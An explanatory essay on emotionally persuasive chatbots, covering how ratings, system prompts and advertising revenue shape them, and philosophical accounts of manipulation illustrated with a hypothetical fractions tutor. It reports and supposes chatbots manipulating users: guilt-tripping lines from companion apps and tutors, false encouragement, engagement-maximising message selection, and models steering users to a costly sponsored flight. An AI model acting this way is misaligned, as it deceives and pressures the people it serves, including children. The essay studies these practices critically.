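# The ethics of emotionally persuasive chatbots and the business models behind them

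## How chatbots appeal to feelings and how their makers earn money

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation with a person in writing or speech. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and compose replies a word or so at a time. People use them to write, shop, study and settle arguments, and also to talk about a divorce or a bad week at work. Some products are built for narrower purposes. A tutoring chatbot coaches a student through exercises, while a companion app offers its chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant.

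In any of these uses, a reply can change how a person feels and therefore what they do next. A discouraged student might try one more problem, or a lonely user might stay up another hour. People disagree about when a company may build such a product, and more sharply when the company earns more if users stay longer or buy more.

### Emotional appeals, persuasion and manipulation

An emotional appeal is an attempt to change what someone believes or does by arousing or calming a feeling. A chatbot can make one in a single sentence, using praise ("You've already done the hard step, so try the last one") or sympathy ("That sounds like a miserable week; shall we sort out one thing at a time?"). A companion app can use guilt when its user signs off for the night ("Leaving already? I waited all day for you"), a shopping assistant can use urgency ("Only two rooms left, so I'd book now"), and almost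 any chatbot can use curiosity ("There's one thing about your plan I haven't mentioned yet"). Few people would condemn every appeal of this kind. Whether the urgent message about hotel rooms is acceptable depends largely on whether only two rooms are left.

To persuade someone, in the everyday sense, is to offer them reasons and leave the choice to them, while to coerce them is to leave them no acceptable alternative. If a student wants to stop for the evening, a tutoring program can persuade her to continue by pointing out that the test is on Friday and that two more problems would cover the type she keeps getting wrong. It would be coercing her if it locked her phone until she finished. If it invented a classmate who had already finished, so that she felt ashamed to stop, most people would call it manipulation.

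Manipulation usually refers to influence that is neither coercion nor honest persuasion and that most people think is wrong. Philosophers dispute the exact definition. Some ask whether the feeling suits the facts, while others ask how the influencer chose the method. Influence that stirs a feeling is not necessarily manipulative. The reminder about Friday may frighten the student, but a little fear may be appropriate in her situation.

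### What sets a chatbot's manner

Much of a chatbot's warmth or pushiness comes from training on people's ratings. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers show human raters pairs of replies to the same message and ask which is better. They train a second model on those choices to predict how a rater would score a reply. Over many rounds, they then adjust the chatbot towards replies with high predicted scores. The chatbot becomes warmer if raters prefer warm replies, though nobody wrote a rule requiring warmth, and more agreeable if they prefer agreement to correction.

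One way a business model can influence a chatbot's character is through the choice of score used in training. A developer can add other signals to the raters' judgments, such as users' thumbs-up clicks or a record of who came back the next day. Training on return visits would favour whatever wording brings people back, whether that is a clear explanation of fractions or a goodbye that makes the user feel guilty for leaving.

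A company can also set a chatbot's manner directly by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before every conversation and that users normally do not see. One firm might write "Be patient, and praise effort rather than talent." Another firm, renting the same model, might write "You are Mia. You miss the user when they are away." The two products would feel like different personalities. Either firm could rewrite its instructions in an afternoon, whereas retraining a model takes far longer.

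Many chatbots store notes about a user, or retrieve passages from earlier conversations, and feed them to the model along with the new message. A tutoring program with a record that a student failed an exam in the spring can reassure her about that exam. A less scrupulous company could use the same record to exploit her insecurity. Companies can also use these records to choose advertisements. OpenAI states in its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* that it may draw on memories and recent chats for this purpose when the user has left memory and personalised ads switched on.

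### Where the money comes from

Every reply costs the company money because it takes time on expensive chips, and many users pay nothing. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, business products, usage-based fees from software developers, and advertising. Other companies also sell in-app purchases, and schools and employers buy access for their students and employees.

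These sources of income differ in how closely they follow engagement, meaning measured use such as minutes, messages or return visits. A subscriber who sends ten messages a month pays the same fee as one who sends a thousand, although the second costs more to serve. Engagement still matters to the seller, since people tend to cancel what they do not use. A school that pays per pupil owes the same however long the pupils practise, though it may not renew a product they do not use. In-app purchases follow time more closely, because each session gives a companion app another chance to sell extra messages or a new voice for its character. Developers' fees are designed to rise with use, and advertising income also tends to rise, because each reply is another place to put an advertisement.

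A business model is engagement-driven when income rises with engagement, whether through advertisements, subscriptions or in-app purchases. It is advertising-funded when third parties pay to reach or influence users. Many companies' models are both, but a companion app that earns its money from in-app sales can be engagement-driven without showing any advertisements.

Advertisers pay in two main ways, per view or per click. Those who pay per view are charged a set price for every thousand times the ad appears, so at $20 per thousand, each appearance brings in two cents. Those who pay per click are charged only when someone follows the link. In its guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, OpenAI recommends a starting maximum of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers can also have the system look for people likely to buy something or take a similar action, while still paying per click.

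OpenAI chooses which advertisement to show through what it calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In a textbook version, a bank and a boot maker compete to advertise to someone asking about mountain trails. The bank bids up to $5 a click and the boot maker up to $3. The system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, say 0.4 for the bank and 0.8 for the boot maker, which gives 2.0 and 2.4. The boot maker wins and pays $2.50 a click, the amount it needed to match the bank's 2.0 (2.50 × 0.8). A more relevant advertisement can therefore beat a higher bid, and the more the system can infer about what a person wants, the better it can match advertisements to that person.

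Longer conversations do not necessarily earn a chatbot's maker more from advertising. Kitson (2026) reports in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* that SE Ranking, a firm that sells search-marketing tools, ran 50,000 prompts in 20 categories. It found advertisements on 25 to 30 per cent of the commercial prompts in ChatGPT, about the same rate as in Google's AI Mode. OpenAI keeps advertisements away from conversations about personal health, mental health and politics. An hour spent consoling someone after a funeral may therefore earn the company nothing from advertisers, while three minutes on running shoes may earn it several dollars. The hour could still earn money indirectly if it makes using the chatbot a habit and the user later asks about something advertisers sell.

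OpenAI lets people on ChatGPT's free plan switch off advertisements, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. When they reach the limit, ChatGPT may show a banner offering a choice between paying for a subscription and turning advertisements back on. OpenAI also states that it does not optimise for time spent.

*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) uses an economic model to show that a company selling both free and paid tiers has a further incentive to advertise heavily in the cheap ones. The ads make those tiers a poorer alternative for people who value the product highly, so the company can charge them more for a better tier. A legal cap on advertising would weaken that effect, but it would also cut the revenue that helps pay for quality, and the company would redesign its tiers in response. In the paper's numerical example, a moderate cap can serve consumers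 better than a very tight one. The example uses chosen numbers, but the incentive to make cheap tiers worse is familiar from other products with a free version.

In sponsored persuasion, a chatbot argues in its own replies for a product that someone has paid to promote, instead of showing an advertisement beside the answer. An obvious way to arrange this is through the chatbot's standing instructions. Wu and colleagues gently nudged twenty-three leading models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of the models recommended it, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a later paper that set out to reproduce the work. The experiment shows that models will comply with such a nudge, but not that any large company gives one.

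Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, propose measuring this kind of influence by how much a commercial interest changes the probability that a chatbot recommends a product to the same user in the same situation. If a chatbot would recommend a hotel in 10 out of 100 conversations without payment and in 25 with it, the influence is 15 percentage points. Naming a product is the most visible form of influence. A commercial interest could also change how an answer is framed, steer the user towards a particular action, or shape the user's tastes over months, and each of these is harder to detect than the last. Researchers have already designed auctions in which advertisers bid to influence the generated text, but Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented commercial system that runs one.

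### Which chatbots carry advertisements

In late 2026 the large chatbots are split. The table updates Qiu and Mei's May 2026 survey of official documents with later changes at OpenAI and Google.

| Product | Advertisements | Position as of |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, below replies, on the Free and Go plans; none on Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Edu | October 2026 |
| Google AI Overviews and AI Mode (both part of Search) | Yes, around the AI-written answer and, in some markets, within AI Overviews | October 2026 |
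| Microsoft Copilot | Yes, below replies | May 2026 |
| Gemini app | None yet; Google is recruiting a director to build them | December 2026 |
| Meta AI | No disclosed paid placement in the chat; conversations may shape advertisements on Meta's other services | May 2026 |
| Perplexity | No paid product listings; users can buy products through the app | May 2026 |
| Claude | None, by public commitment | May 2026 |

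ChatGPT's advertising programme has grown fastest. OpenAI began showing advertisements to logged-in adults in the United States on February 9, 2026, and by August had expanded to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to the company's running account, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By October 21, advertisements were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The company said more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week.

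Advertising still earns OpenAI little per user. At the end of August, the company reported annualized advertising revenue of $1 billion, up from a reported $100 million or so six weeks into the test. That is less than a dollar a year for each of the more than one billion people who used ChatGPT each week, although many of them paid for an ad-free plan or lived where the ads had not arrived. The Go plan, which also carries ads, cost $8 a month when OpenAI unveiled it, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT confirms ads are coming to the AI chatbot*, or $96 a year.

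Whether a ChatGPT user sees these advertisements depends first on the user's plan, then on age, location and the subject of the conversation. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), a large-scale analysis for the Brookings Institution, examines who sees them on the free and low-cost tiers. Using data on American desktop users, Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* that advertisements appeared in 47% of conversations about video gaming and a rising share of those about retail.

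OpenAI tries to identify users under 18, partly by predicting age from behaviour, and shows no advertisements to those it identifies. It does show advertisements to people who have not logged in, whose age it cannot check through an account, and describes these advertisements as suitable for all audiences. According to *Monetizing Intelligence*, US senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, that would ban chatbot advertising to minors.

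Google has started by putting advertisements in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Sood (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that in October Google extended them to ten more countries, including India, Canada and Nigeria, and began placing them after follow-up questions as well in the United States. Google says the average AI Mode search is three times as long as an ordinary one, which gives it more text about what the person wants. According to Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, searches with AI also earn Google less than traditional ones, which gives the company a reason to find new places to put advertisements.

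Google's Gemini app also looks likely to carry advertisements. In December 2025 Google's head of global advertising said there were no current plans for them, but by April 2026 its chief business officer was open to the idea. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, then found a job listing for an engineering director to build them. Horne (2026) reports in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* that Google wants models that combine clues from several messages to tell when someone might be about to buy, and wants paid content to be clearly distinguishable. After the Bureau contacted Google, the company changed "Ads" in the job title to "Monetization" but did not change the description. It has given no launch date.

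Microsoft also uses the whole conversation in a session to choose an advertisement to show in Copilot, and introduces it with a line explaining its connection to the discussion. The advertisement appears below the answer but is tied more closely to the conversation than a plain banner would be. Anthropic, by contrast, promised in February to keep Claude free of advertisements and mocked OpenAI's plans in a Super Bowl commercial, as MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Has Ads* (2026) reported. The promise covers both sponsored links beside the conversation and paid influence on the replies.

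A chatbot that shows no advertisements may still have ties to the advertising industry. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) measured the network traffic of 20 chatbots and found that 12 of them contacted outside advertising services, often many in a single session. Some of that traffic may only help a company measure its own marketing. Meta, by contrast, uses people's conversations with its chatbot to help choose the advertisements they later see on Facebook or Instagram.

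## The view that an emotional appeal is honest when the feeling fits the facts

Business models complicate the ethics of emotional appeals, so it helps to begin with a chatbot that has no aim except to teach. Suppose a girl is practising fractions with a tutoring chatbot. She gets the same problem wrong twice and types that she wants to give up. The tutor could answer in any of three ways:

- (a) "You solved four of these six last week, and this one uses the same step."
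- (b) "I would be so sad if you left now."
- (c) "Everyone else has finished."

A teacher's remark might keep a student working partly by making her feel hopeful, guilty or ashamed. Most people would be glad to hear a teacher appeal to hope but uneasy about an appeal to guilt. One explanation is that the hope is fitting, meaning that it suits the facts, and the guilt is not. Hope is fitting when success is likely, for example, and fear is fitting when danger is real. On this view, an emotional appeal is honest when it arouses a fitting emotion and manipulative when it works by arousing an unfitting one.

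### Why "bypassing reason" is a poor test

The more familiar idea that manipulation bypasses reason is hard to turn into a definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) shows. The idea appeals to people because they usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion. Taken literally, bypassing reason means changing what someone does without any input from her deliberation, as people imagine hypnosis or subliminal advertising to do. Hardly any everyday manipulation works that way, and the girl who reads "I would be so sad" can think about it, resent it and leave anyway.

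Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the person affected is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Misdirection fits this definition well, but guilt trips do not, because their targets usually notice them. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, the philosopher Anne Barnhill imagines a father who objects to the cost of his daughter Janice's holiday in Brazil but tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice may see what he is doing and still feel guilty enough to cancel the trip. Some philosophers reply that a manipulator hides the intention rather than the influence, but a teenager can manipulate a parent by nagging for a new phone without hiding either.

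On a third version, an influence is manipulative if it brings anything other than reasons into a decision. This is far too broad, because it would make graphic warnings about smoking manipulative, as well as wearing a clean shirt to a job interview. Line (a) would also be manipulative if the student carries on because it cheered her up. A defender could widen "reason" to include some appeals to feeling, but would then have to say which ones, which is the question the definition was supposed to answer.

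An unemotional appeal can also be dishonest. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, McKenna (2025) describes a historian who manipulates readers by setting out facts in a neutral tone but selecting only those that flatter a favourite figure. By contrast, a video of a factory farm with almost no narration can give viewers moral reasons that nobody states, and a viewer who changes her mind after watching it may be responding rationally.

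### Dow's argument for persuading with feeling

Dow (2019), in *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, starts from two claims. The first, PROPRIETY, is that persuasion should convince people on grounds that help to justify what they come to favour. The second, ANTI-AUSTERITY, reads: "It is not required that persuasion's methods be dispassionate." The two conflict if feelings cannot help to justify anything, and most people would then sooner drop the second. Dow thinks this would be a mistake, because it goes against ordinary judgments about good speeches and would favour white middle-class men in public debate over people who persuade more emotively.

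His main example is a speech by Sojourner Truth, an American campaigner born into slavery, at a women's convention in Akron, Ohio, in 1851. "I have as much muscle as any man," she told the audience, and listed the ploughing, reaping and mowing she had done. If a man's intellect holds a quart and a woman's a pint, she asked, why shouldn't the woman have her little pint full? She added that men need not fear women would take too much, because they could take no more than the pint would hold. Truth invites her audience to admire women's work, feel indignant at their treatment and laugh a little at their opponents. Few people would say she should have left these feelings out.

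Dow reconstructs the speech as an argument in which each emotion is a kind of interim conclusion, supported by evidence and supplying a premise for the next step. Women do the same heavy work as men, and the audience, recognising how much they contribute, admires them. Treating such people so much worse than men is unjust, and the audience registers the injustice by feeling indignant. The opposition rests on a confused fear about pints and quarts, which the audience finds ridiculous. If opposing women's suffrage is unjust and absurd, nobody should oppose it.

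This view draws on Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which lists the listeners' emotional state as one of three kinds of "proof" a speaker can use, along with the speaker's character and the argument itself. Aristotle observed that feelings push judgment in particular directions. A hostile listener leans towards a guilty verdict, and a hopeful one expects good things to happen. Emotions therefore influence what listeners conclude as well as how alert they are.

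Line (a) has the same structure as Truth's speech:

1. Last week you solved four of six problems like this one.
2. This problem uses the same step.
3. So you have a good chance of solving it. (Hope)
4. If you have a good chance of solving it, another try is worthwhile.
5. So another try is worthwhile.

The student may experience the third step as a lift in her mood rather than as a thought in words. Line (b) has no equivalent of the first two steps, because the tutor's sadness is not evidence about how likely she is to succeed with fractions or whether she would be better off going to bed.

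Dow considers only persuasion that aims at belief, so the argument establishes that another try is worthwhile, but it is still up to her to try. He also accepts that only empirical work could show whether audiences reason this way.

### What an emotion has to be like

Dow argues that an emotion can play this part only if the argument it belongs to meets three conditions. First, the listener must draw the inference and accept the conclusion because the premises seem true or likely, though she need not examine the logic. Second, the premises must have some justification to pass on to the conclusion. When the prophet Jonah warned the people of Nineveh of destruction, their fear could justify a change of conduct only to the extent that they had good grounds for expecting it. Third, unless the listener can see for herself that a premise is true, she must be committed to it rather than merely entertain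 it.

This view therefore requires the emotions involved to resemble beliefs in two ways. Evidence must be able to justify them, and feeling one must involve accepting that things are as the emotion presents them. They need not be beliefs, and there is reason to doubt that they are, since people can fear a dog they know to be harmless. But a feeling that rests only on imagination, such as a reader's pity for Anna Karenina, cannot justify a conclusion about the real world.

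Some philosophers think of emotions as a kind of perception, so that we detect danger through fear much as we detect rain through sight. On this view, a feeling is itself evidence. Dow rejects this with an example from the philosopher Michael Brady. A bull's sharp horns and rapid advance give a walker good reason to think it dangerous, and the walker's fear adds no further reason. Likewise, in the tutoring case, the student's hope is not extra evidence that she will solve the problem. All the evidence lies in last week's answers, so a warmer tone cannot make her hope any better founded.

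Brady's own work suggests that emotion can play a less direct role by fixing people's attention on something and prompting them to look for reasons. Line (c) might do this. Stung by it, the student could look back through her work, find four correct answers and sensibly decide to continue. Dow replies that an appeal's legitimacy should depend on the grounds the speaker offers, not on what the listener later finds for herself. He does not regard this as wholly decisive, but it seems right about line (c), where the tutor would deserve no credit for the student's search.

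### Manipulation as trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) explains how an appeal to feeling can go wrong. He compares a manipulator to someone adjusting another person's psychological levers away from their ideal settings. Philosophers call this a trickery account because it treats manipulation as a broader form of lying.

Each lever has its own ideal. Beliefs should be true. Attention should go to what is true and relevant, so a manipulator can use an accurate statement to distract someone from what is relevant. Desires should follow what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and temptation works against this. Emotions should suit the facts and make each thing stand out only as much as it matters.

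Noggle illustrates the two ideals for emotion with everyday examples. In one, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry about it when regret would be enough. In the other, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant. It is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. He is trying to make his preference count for more in her decision than it should. His sulking doesn't change her beliefs, because she already knew what he wanted.

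Line (b) works like Hansel's sulk, by encouraging the student to give the tutor's sadness a lot of weight when she decides how to spend her evening. If a chatbot has no sadness, it is also faking the feeling, but the line would be just as manipulative from a human tutor who really was sad.

Line (c) is harder to judge without more context. If it is false, the tutor has lied. Even if it is true, it is usually irrelevant, because working more slowly than other pupils is no reason for shame. But if the student has just typed that nobody could possibly do this problem, the other pupils' success is relevant, and a tutor who mentioned it kindly would be correcting a mistake.

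Vivid language is acceptable on this view. Noggle says that describing starving children in detail so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight is a kind of counselling, even though the method is not strictly rational. The same technique is manipulation if the speaker means to move the listener's feelings away from what the facts warrant.

### When line (a) is false

If the student had solved only one of the six problems, line (a) would give her the same hope, but the hope would no longer fit the facts. If the tutor's makers had told it to inflate scores, Noggle would call the result manipulation, because he counts lying as a form of manipulation.

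Dow takes a belief to be justified when it has the kind of basis that makes truth more likely. A student who trusts a normally reliable tutor may therefore be justified in believing something false. Her hope would be reasonable, given what she had heard, but it would not fit the facts. Dow's account therefore needs a supplement, because a test of honesty has to cover the facts as well as the student's grounds.

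The error could also be innocent. The software might have opened another pupil's record, or the language model might have produced a plausible number without consulting any record. Noggle judges manipulation by what the influencer believes to be true and appropriate. He points out that a person who sincerely says something false has not lied, and that forbidding manipulation is of little use if people cannot tell when they are doing it. By his definition, an honest error is not manipulative, though it may be open to other criticism. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard based on whether the resulting belief or feeling is actually faulty.

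The objective standard is easier to apply to chatbots than Noggle's, which he admits is difficult to use even on people. To decide whether Smith manipulated Jones into anger, one would have to know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry Smith thought Jones already was, and what effect Smith expected to have. It is unclear whether a language model has opinions of this kind at all, and its maker's intentions may be hard to discover. But anyone with access to the student's log can count last week's correct answers. A drawback of the objective standard is that it treats a software bug and a deliberate fraud alike, even though intentions still matter in assigning blame.

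Fit is also a matter of degree. Solving four problems out of six justifies encouraging a student to try again, but not telling her, "You'll sail through Friday's test." Noggle concedes that no formula settles how much feeling a situation calls for, and reasonable people disagree. Barnhill recalls that her friends argued over Barack Obama's "Yes We Can" speeches. Most thought the hope they inspired was appropriate, while some agreed with her that it went beyond the facts but saw nothing wrong with that. A tutor will face borderline cases too, but telling a student that she solved four problems when she solved one is not a borderline case.

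### Barnhill on self-interest

Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but thinks it is too broad. In one of her invented cases, the adviser Karl Rove tells President George W. Bush that tough-looking decisions, including the invasion of Iraq, will get him re-elected. Bush is moved by excessive self-interest, and so falls short of an ideal that Rove recognises. Yet Rove seems to have advised rather than manipulated him. Barnhill concludes that manipulation makes a person fall short of an ideal "in ways typically not in her self-interest", or in ways unlikely to serve that interest in the particular situation.

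The word "typically" matters because manipulation can benefit its target. In another of Barnhill's cases, a stubborn patient refuses his heart medicine until a nurse flirtatiously asks whether he is going to make her beg. The medicine is good for him, but Barnhill still counts the flirting as manipulation. Line (b) is similar. Ten more minutes of fractions might help the student, but a tendency to stay whenever someone claims to be sad will not generally serve her well.

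The two accounts can differ on tutoring. A tutor that deliberately made the student care too much about winning the class maths prize would be manipulating her by Noggle's definition, but perhaps not by Barnhill's. That result is less comfortable when the person being influenced is a child than when it is a president. Barnhill also doesn't count plain lies as manipulation, though she admits that this exclusion may look ad hoc. By her definition, the false version of line (a) is a lie, not manipulation. The dispute is mostly about the label, since the tutor has deceived the student either way.

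### Nagging and guilt

A more serious objection is that people can manipulate by pressure, without deceiving anyone. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient remains unconvinced but takes the drug because refusing would be awkward. On this pressure account, manipulation involves more pressure than rational persuasion but less than coercion. Most of its supporters think pressure is only one form of manipulation.

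Line (b) can work in the same way. Suppose the student knows that the tutor's sadness should not decide the matter, and feels no guilt. But the program repeats the line whenever she tries to close the window, and eventually she does another problem to make it stop. She has formed no false belief and feels no unfitting emotion. Nothing is wrong if fit is the only test, although most people would say the program had manipulated her.

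One response is to treat manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow proposed something like this in 1978, defining manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. This covers more cases, but it does not explain why two such different methods both count as manipulation.

Noggle has since tried to unite trickery and pressure in a single account. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), he argues that manipulative pressure succeeds only when its target acts akratically (against her better judgment), as when the student thinks she should stop and carries on anyway. On this view, trickery leads people into mistaken beliefs or feelings, and pressure leads them into mistaken choices. Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) develops this into his Mistake Account, on which all manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake.

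The philosopher Shlomo Cohen has questioned the claim about akrasia, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as unsettled. The student's case gives a reason for doubt. If another problem takes two minutes and the pleading would go on for ten, giving in may be the sensible choice, and the pressure would have worked without any mistake on her part. Noggle could answer that the program has made leaving more unpleasant, which is more like mild coercion than manipulation. That would save the definition but require reclassifying some ordinary nagging.

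Cohen doubts that any strict definition is possible. He thinks an influence is more manipulative the more it resembles operating a person like a machine, and that much manipulation, such as soothing someone's insecurities to ease a conversation, is harmless. The two philosophers will each present their own view and answer the other's in an issue planned for September 2026, and four more philosophers will comment in March 2027, according to De Marco and Davies in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*.

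Supporters of the view that honest appeals arouse fitting feelings can answer the objection by treating fit as necessary but not sufficient. Even line (a) becomes nagging by the fifth repetition, although the student's record has not changed. A good tutor has to know when to drop the subject, and a test of fit is not enough to decide that.

### Misleading a student for her own good

Suppose a kind teacher deliberately tells a student the false version of line (a), and the student is encouraged, tries again and gets the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a comparable case, in which a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that later gives her more career options and makes her better at thinking for herself. If manipulation is wrong because it undermines people's control over their own lives, it is not obvious what either teacher did wrong.

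Philosophers distinguish two ways in which manipulation might be excusable. If it is pro tanto wrong, it is wrong to some extent, but other considerations may outweigh the wrong. On this view, an interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is may be justified on balance, but it would still have been better to get the answer honestly. If manipulation is only prima facie wrong, there is a presumption against it, which the circumstances may remove altogether. A footballer who feints to send a defender the wrong way, for example, has nothing to regret. Marcia Baron combines the two ideas, holding that some manipulation is not wrong at all and that the rest is wrong to a degree that other considerations can outweigh.

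The kind teacher looks more like the interrogator than the footballer, since the student has not agreed to be bluffed, so the question is whether the benefit outweighs the wrong. In 1996, Noggle allowed that manipulation might sometimes be the only way to bring someone into a better state, and that whether it was permissible would depend partly on how important that state was. In his 2025 book, he holds that manipulation is always presumptively immoral but can be justified in extreme situations.

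A fractions exercise is hardly an extreme situation, and the teacher has honest alternatives. "You got one of these six last week, but you made the same slip each time, so let's fix that" is true and also offers hope. Patricia Greenspan has suggested that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of a particular relationship, and students rely on tutors to tell them how they are doing. Despite the happy ending, the lie can do harm, because a girl who thinks she can already do most of these problems may decide not to revise them before Friday. Massimo Renzo also objects that even benevolent manipulation imposes the manipulator's end on someone who should be free to choose her own.

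### Children

Many users of a fractions tutor will be children, who are often poor judges of whether a feeling fits the facts. An eight-year-old may not know how encouraging a score of four out of six should be, or whether a computer program can be sad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, if manipulation is a kind of trickery, less intellectually sophisticated people will be especially vulnerable to it. Whether hope fits still depends on the child's record, not on her ability to assess it, so this does not refute the view. But she cannot enforce the standard herself, so the company that makes the tutor has to, or a parent or school with access to the log.

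A young child may also respond to a fitting appeal for the wrong reason. Dow's model requires the evidence to move the listener, even if she never reflects on the inference. But a child might carry on only because a friendly voice praised her, in which case "You're a star!" would have worked as well as the facts in line (a). A developer could check whether children become more willing to continue when the tutor truthfully reports a better record. If they respond the same way to one correct answer as to four, the tutor's honesty has little effect on their decision to continue, whether or not the encouragement helps them learn.

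An adult who checks the log can confirm that line (a) was true and that hope was reasonable. But the log may not show why the program chose that sentence over another. On Michael Klenk's indifference account, that reason determines whether the program was manipulating her.

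## The view that manipulation depends on how the system chooses its words

Suppose two tutoring programs send the girl practising fractions the same true sentence: (a) "You solved four of these six last week, and this one uses the same step." Developers built the first program to tell students how they are doing, and it sends (a) because her record is the most useful thing she could hear just then. The developers of the second tested hundreds of encouraging messages on thousands of students and had it send whichever kept them in the app longest. For students like her, that message was (a).

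Her hope fits the facts in both cases, so checking whether it fits cannot distinguish the two programs. Many people would still trust one program more than the other. The program that maximises session length would have sent line (c), "Everyone else has finished," if shame had kept students at their screens a minute longer.

### The indifference account

On the indifference account, that difference settles whether the program is manipulating her. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) identifies manipulation by two features. First, the influence has a goal, which rules out accidents such as the alarm a very tall stranger may cause by walking into a room. Second, the aim of revealing reasons to the person does not explain why the influencer chose that method over others.

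Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, gives a more formal version, in which M is the influencer and S the target. M aims to manipulate S if and only if:

1. M aims for S to do, think or feel something by some method; and
2. M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons S may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Here M is the tutoring company or its program, S is the student, and the method is line (a). Both programs meet condition 1, since both aim to get her to try again. Only the session-length program meets condition 2, because it would have sent any sentence that kept students longer, whether or not it was informative. So the same true sentence is manipulative only when the session-length program sends it.

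Neither condition specifies the influencer's motives. A company might want long sessions purely for the money and still have its tutor say only what helps a student decide whether to continue, and Klenk would not call that manipulation. By this definition, a parent who knows why his child should go to bed still manipulates her if he says whatever gets her there fastest.

A person can manipulate others even with good arguments. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) borrows the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election. She would presumably drop them if slogans polled better. Klenk originally called the fault carelessness, but changed the word because many manipulators plan with great care. They don't care, however, whether their method shows anyone a reason. They resemble the philosopher Harry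 Frankfurt's bullshitter, who, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether his words are true.

If this view is right, nobody can reliably detect manipulation from the words alone. Klenk points out that "You promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair complaint. Software that scanned chatbot transcripts for emotional language would often confuse the two.

Klenk treats it as a separate question whether a person's resulting belief or action is manipulated. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) proposes that it is manipulated only if an injustice explains how it came about. In Shakespeare's play, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful. Even if the belief had been true, Othello could still have complained about how Iago led him to it. A student who learned how the session-length program worked might make a similar complaint, if she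 is entitled to a tutor that attends to her interests. Her complaint would be milder, since what she heard was both true and useful.

### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) argue instead that concealment is what makes manipulation wrong. They define manipulation as hidden influence because a person who knows that someone is trying to influence her can take that into account, and the decision remains hers. Friends who openly parade martinis in front of a man who shouldn't drink are tempting him without manipulating him. But if they secretly arrange for him to come across articles about the calories in alcohol, they are manipulating him, even though he ends up making what he considers the better choice.

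The same three philosophers argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) that online manipulation can cost people money, but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy, their control over their own decisions. Klenk and Hancock reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. If so, experiments would be needed to find out whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy, since this would not follow from the definition of manipulation.

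Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum answer the objection that people usually notice nagging and guilt trips. They argue that if the target cannot resist, the influencer has coerced her, and if she can resist but gives in, the influencer has persuaded her with a bad reason. This preserves their definition, but it implies that a tutor that kept repeating line (b), about how sad it would be if the student left, would not be manipulating her if she saw through it.

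Klenk adds the case of Zaire, who works in online marketing and knows exactly why she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans for children and tries to ignore the ads, but they make her start to doubt her decision. She still seems to be a target of manipulation, even though neither the method nor the motive is hidden from her.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would end when the target uncovered it, so whether a company manipulates its users would depend partly on how alert they are. The obvious remedy would then be to teach users to spot tricks, when it might be better to stop the company from using them.

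Suppose the session-length tutor showed every student an on-screen notice saying, "We pick the messages that keep people practising longest." On the hidden-influence account, this would largely end the manipulation of a student who read and understood it, because little would remain hidden from her. On Klenk's account, the messages would be as manipulative as before, because the company would still be picking them in the same way. The notice would help her discount what she reads, but it would not give the company any reason to prefer (a) to (c).

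Supporters of the hidden-influence account also have to say what must be hidden. It could be the goal, the psychological mechanism or how the message was produced. Klenk notes that if it is how the message was produced, any undisclosed AI-written message would be manipulative, even a mundane one.

### Whether a program without intentions can manipulate

Perhaps nobody at the session-length company wanted to shame a child. Companies often use A/B testing, in which they show different versions of a page or message to different users and compare the results. Some tools adopt the winning version automatically, so if a message that makes users feel guilty wins, it goes out to every user without anyone having decided to use guilt.

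The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several answers to the question of whether such a system manipulates people:

- **No intent needed.** Manipulation requires no state of mind at all, so the program manipulates students if its influence is of the right kind.
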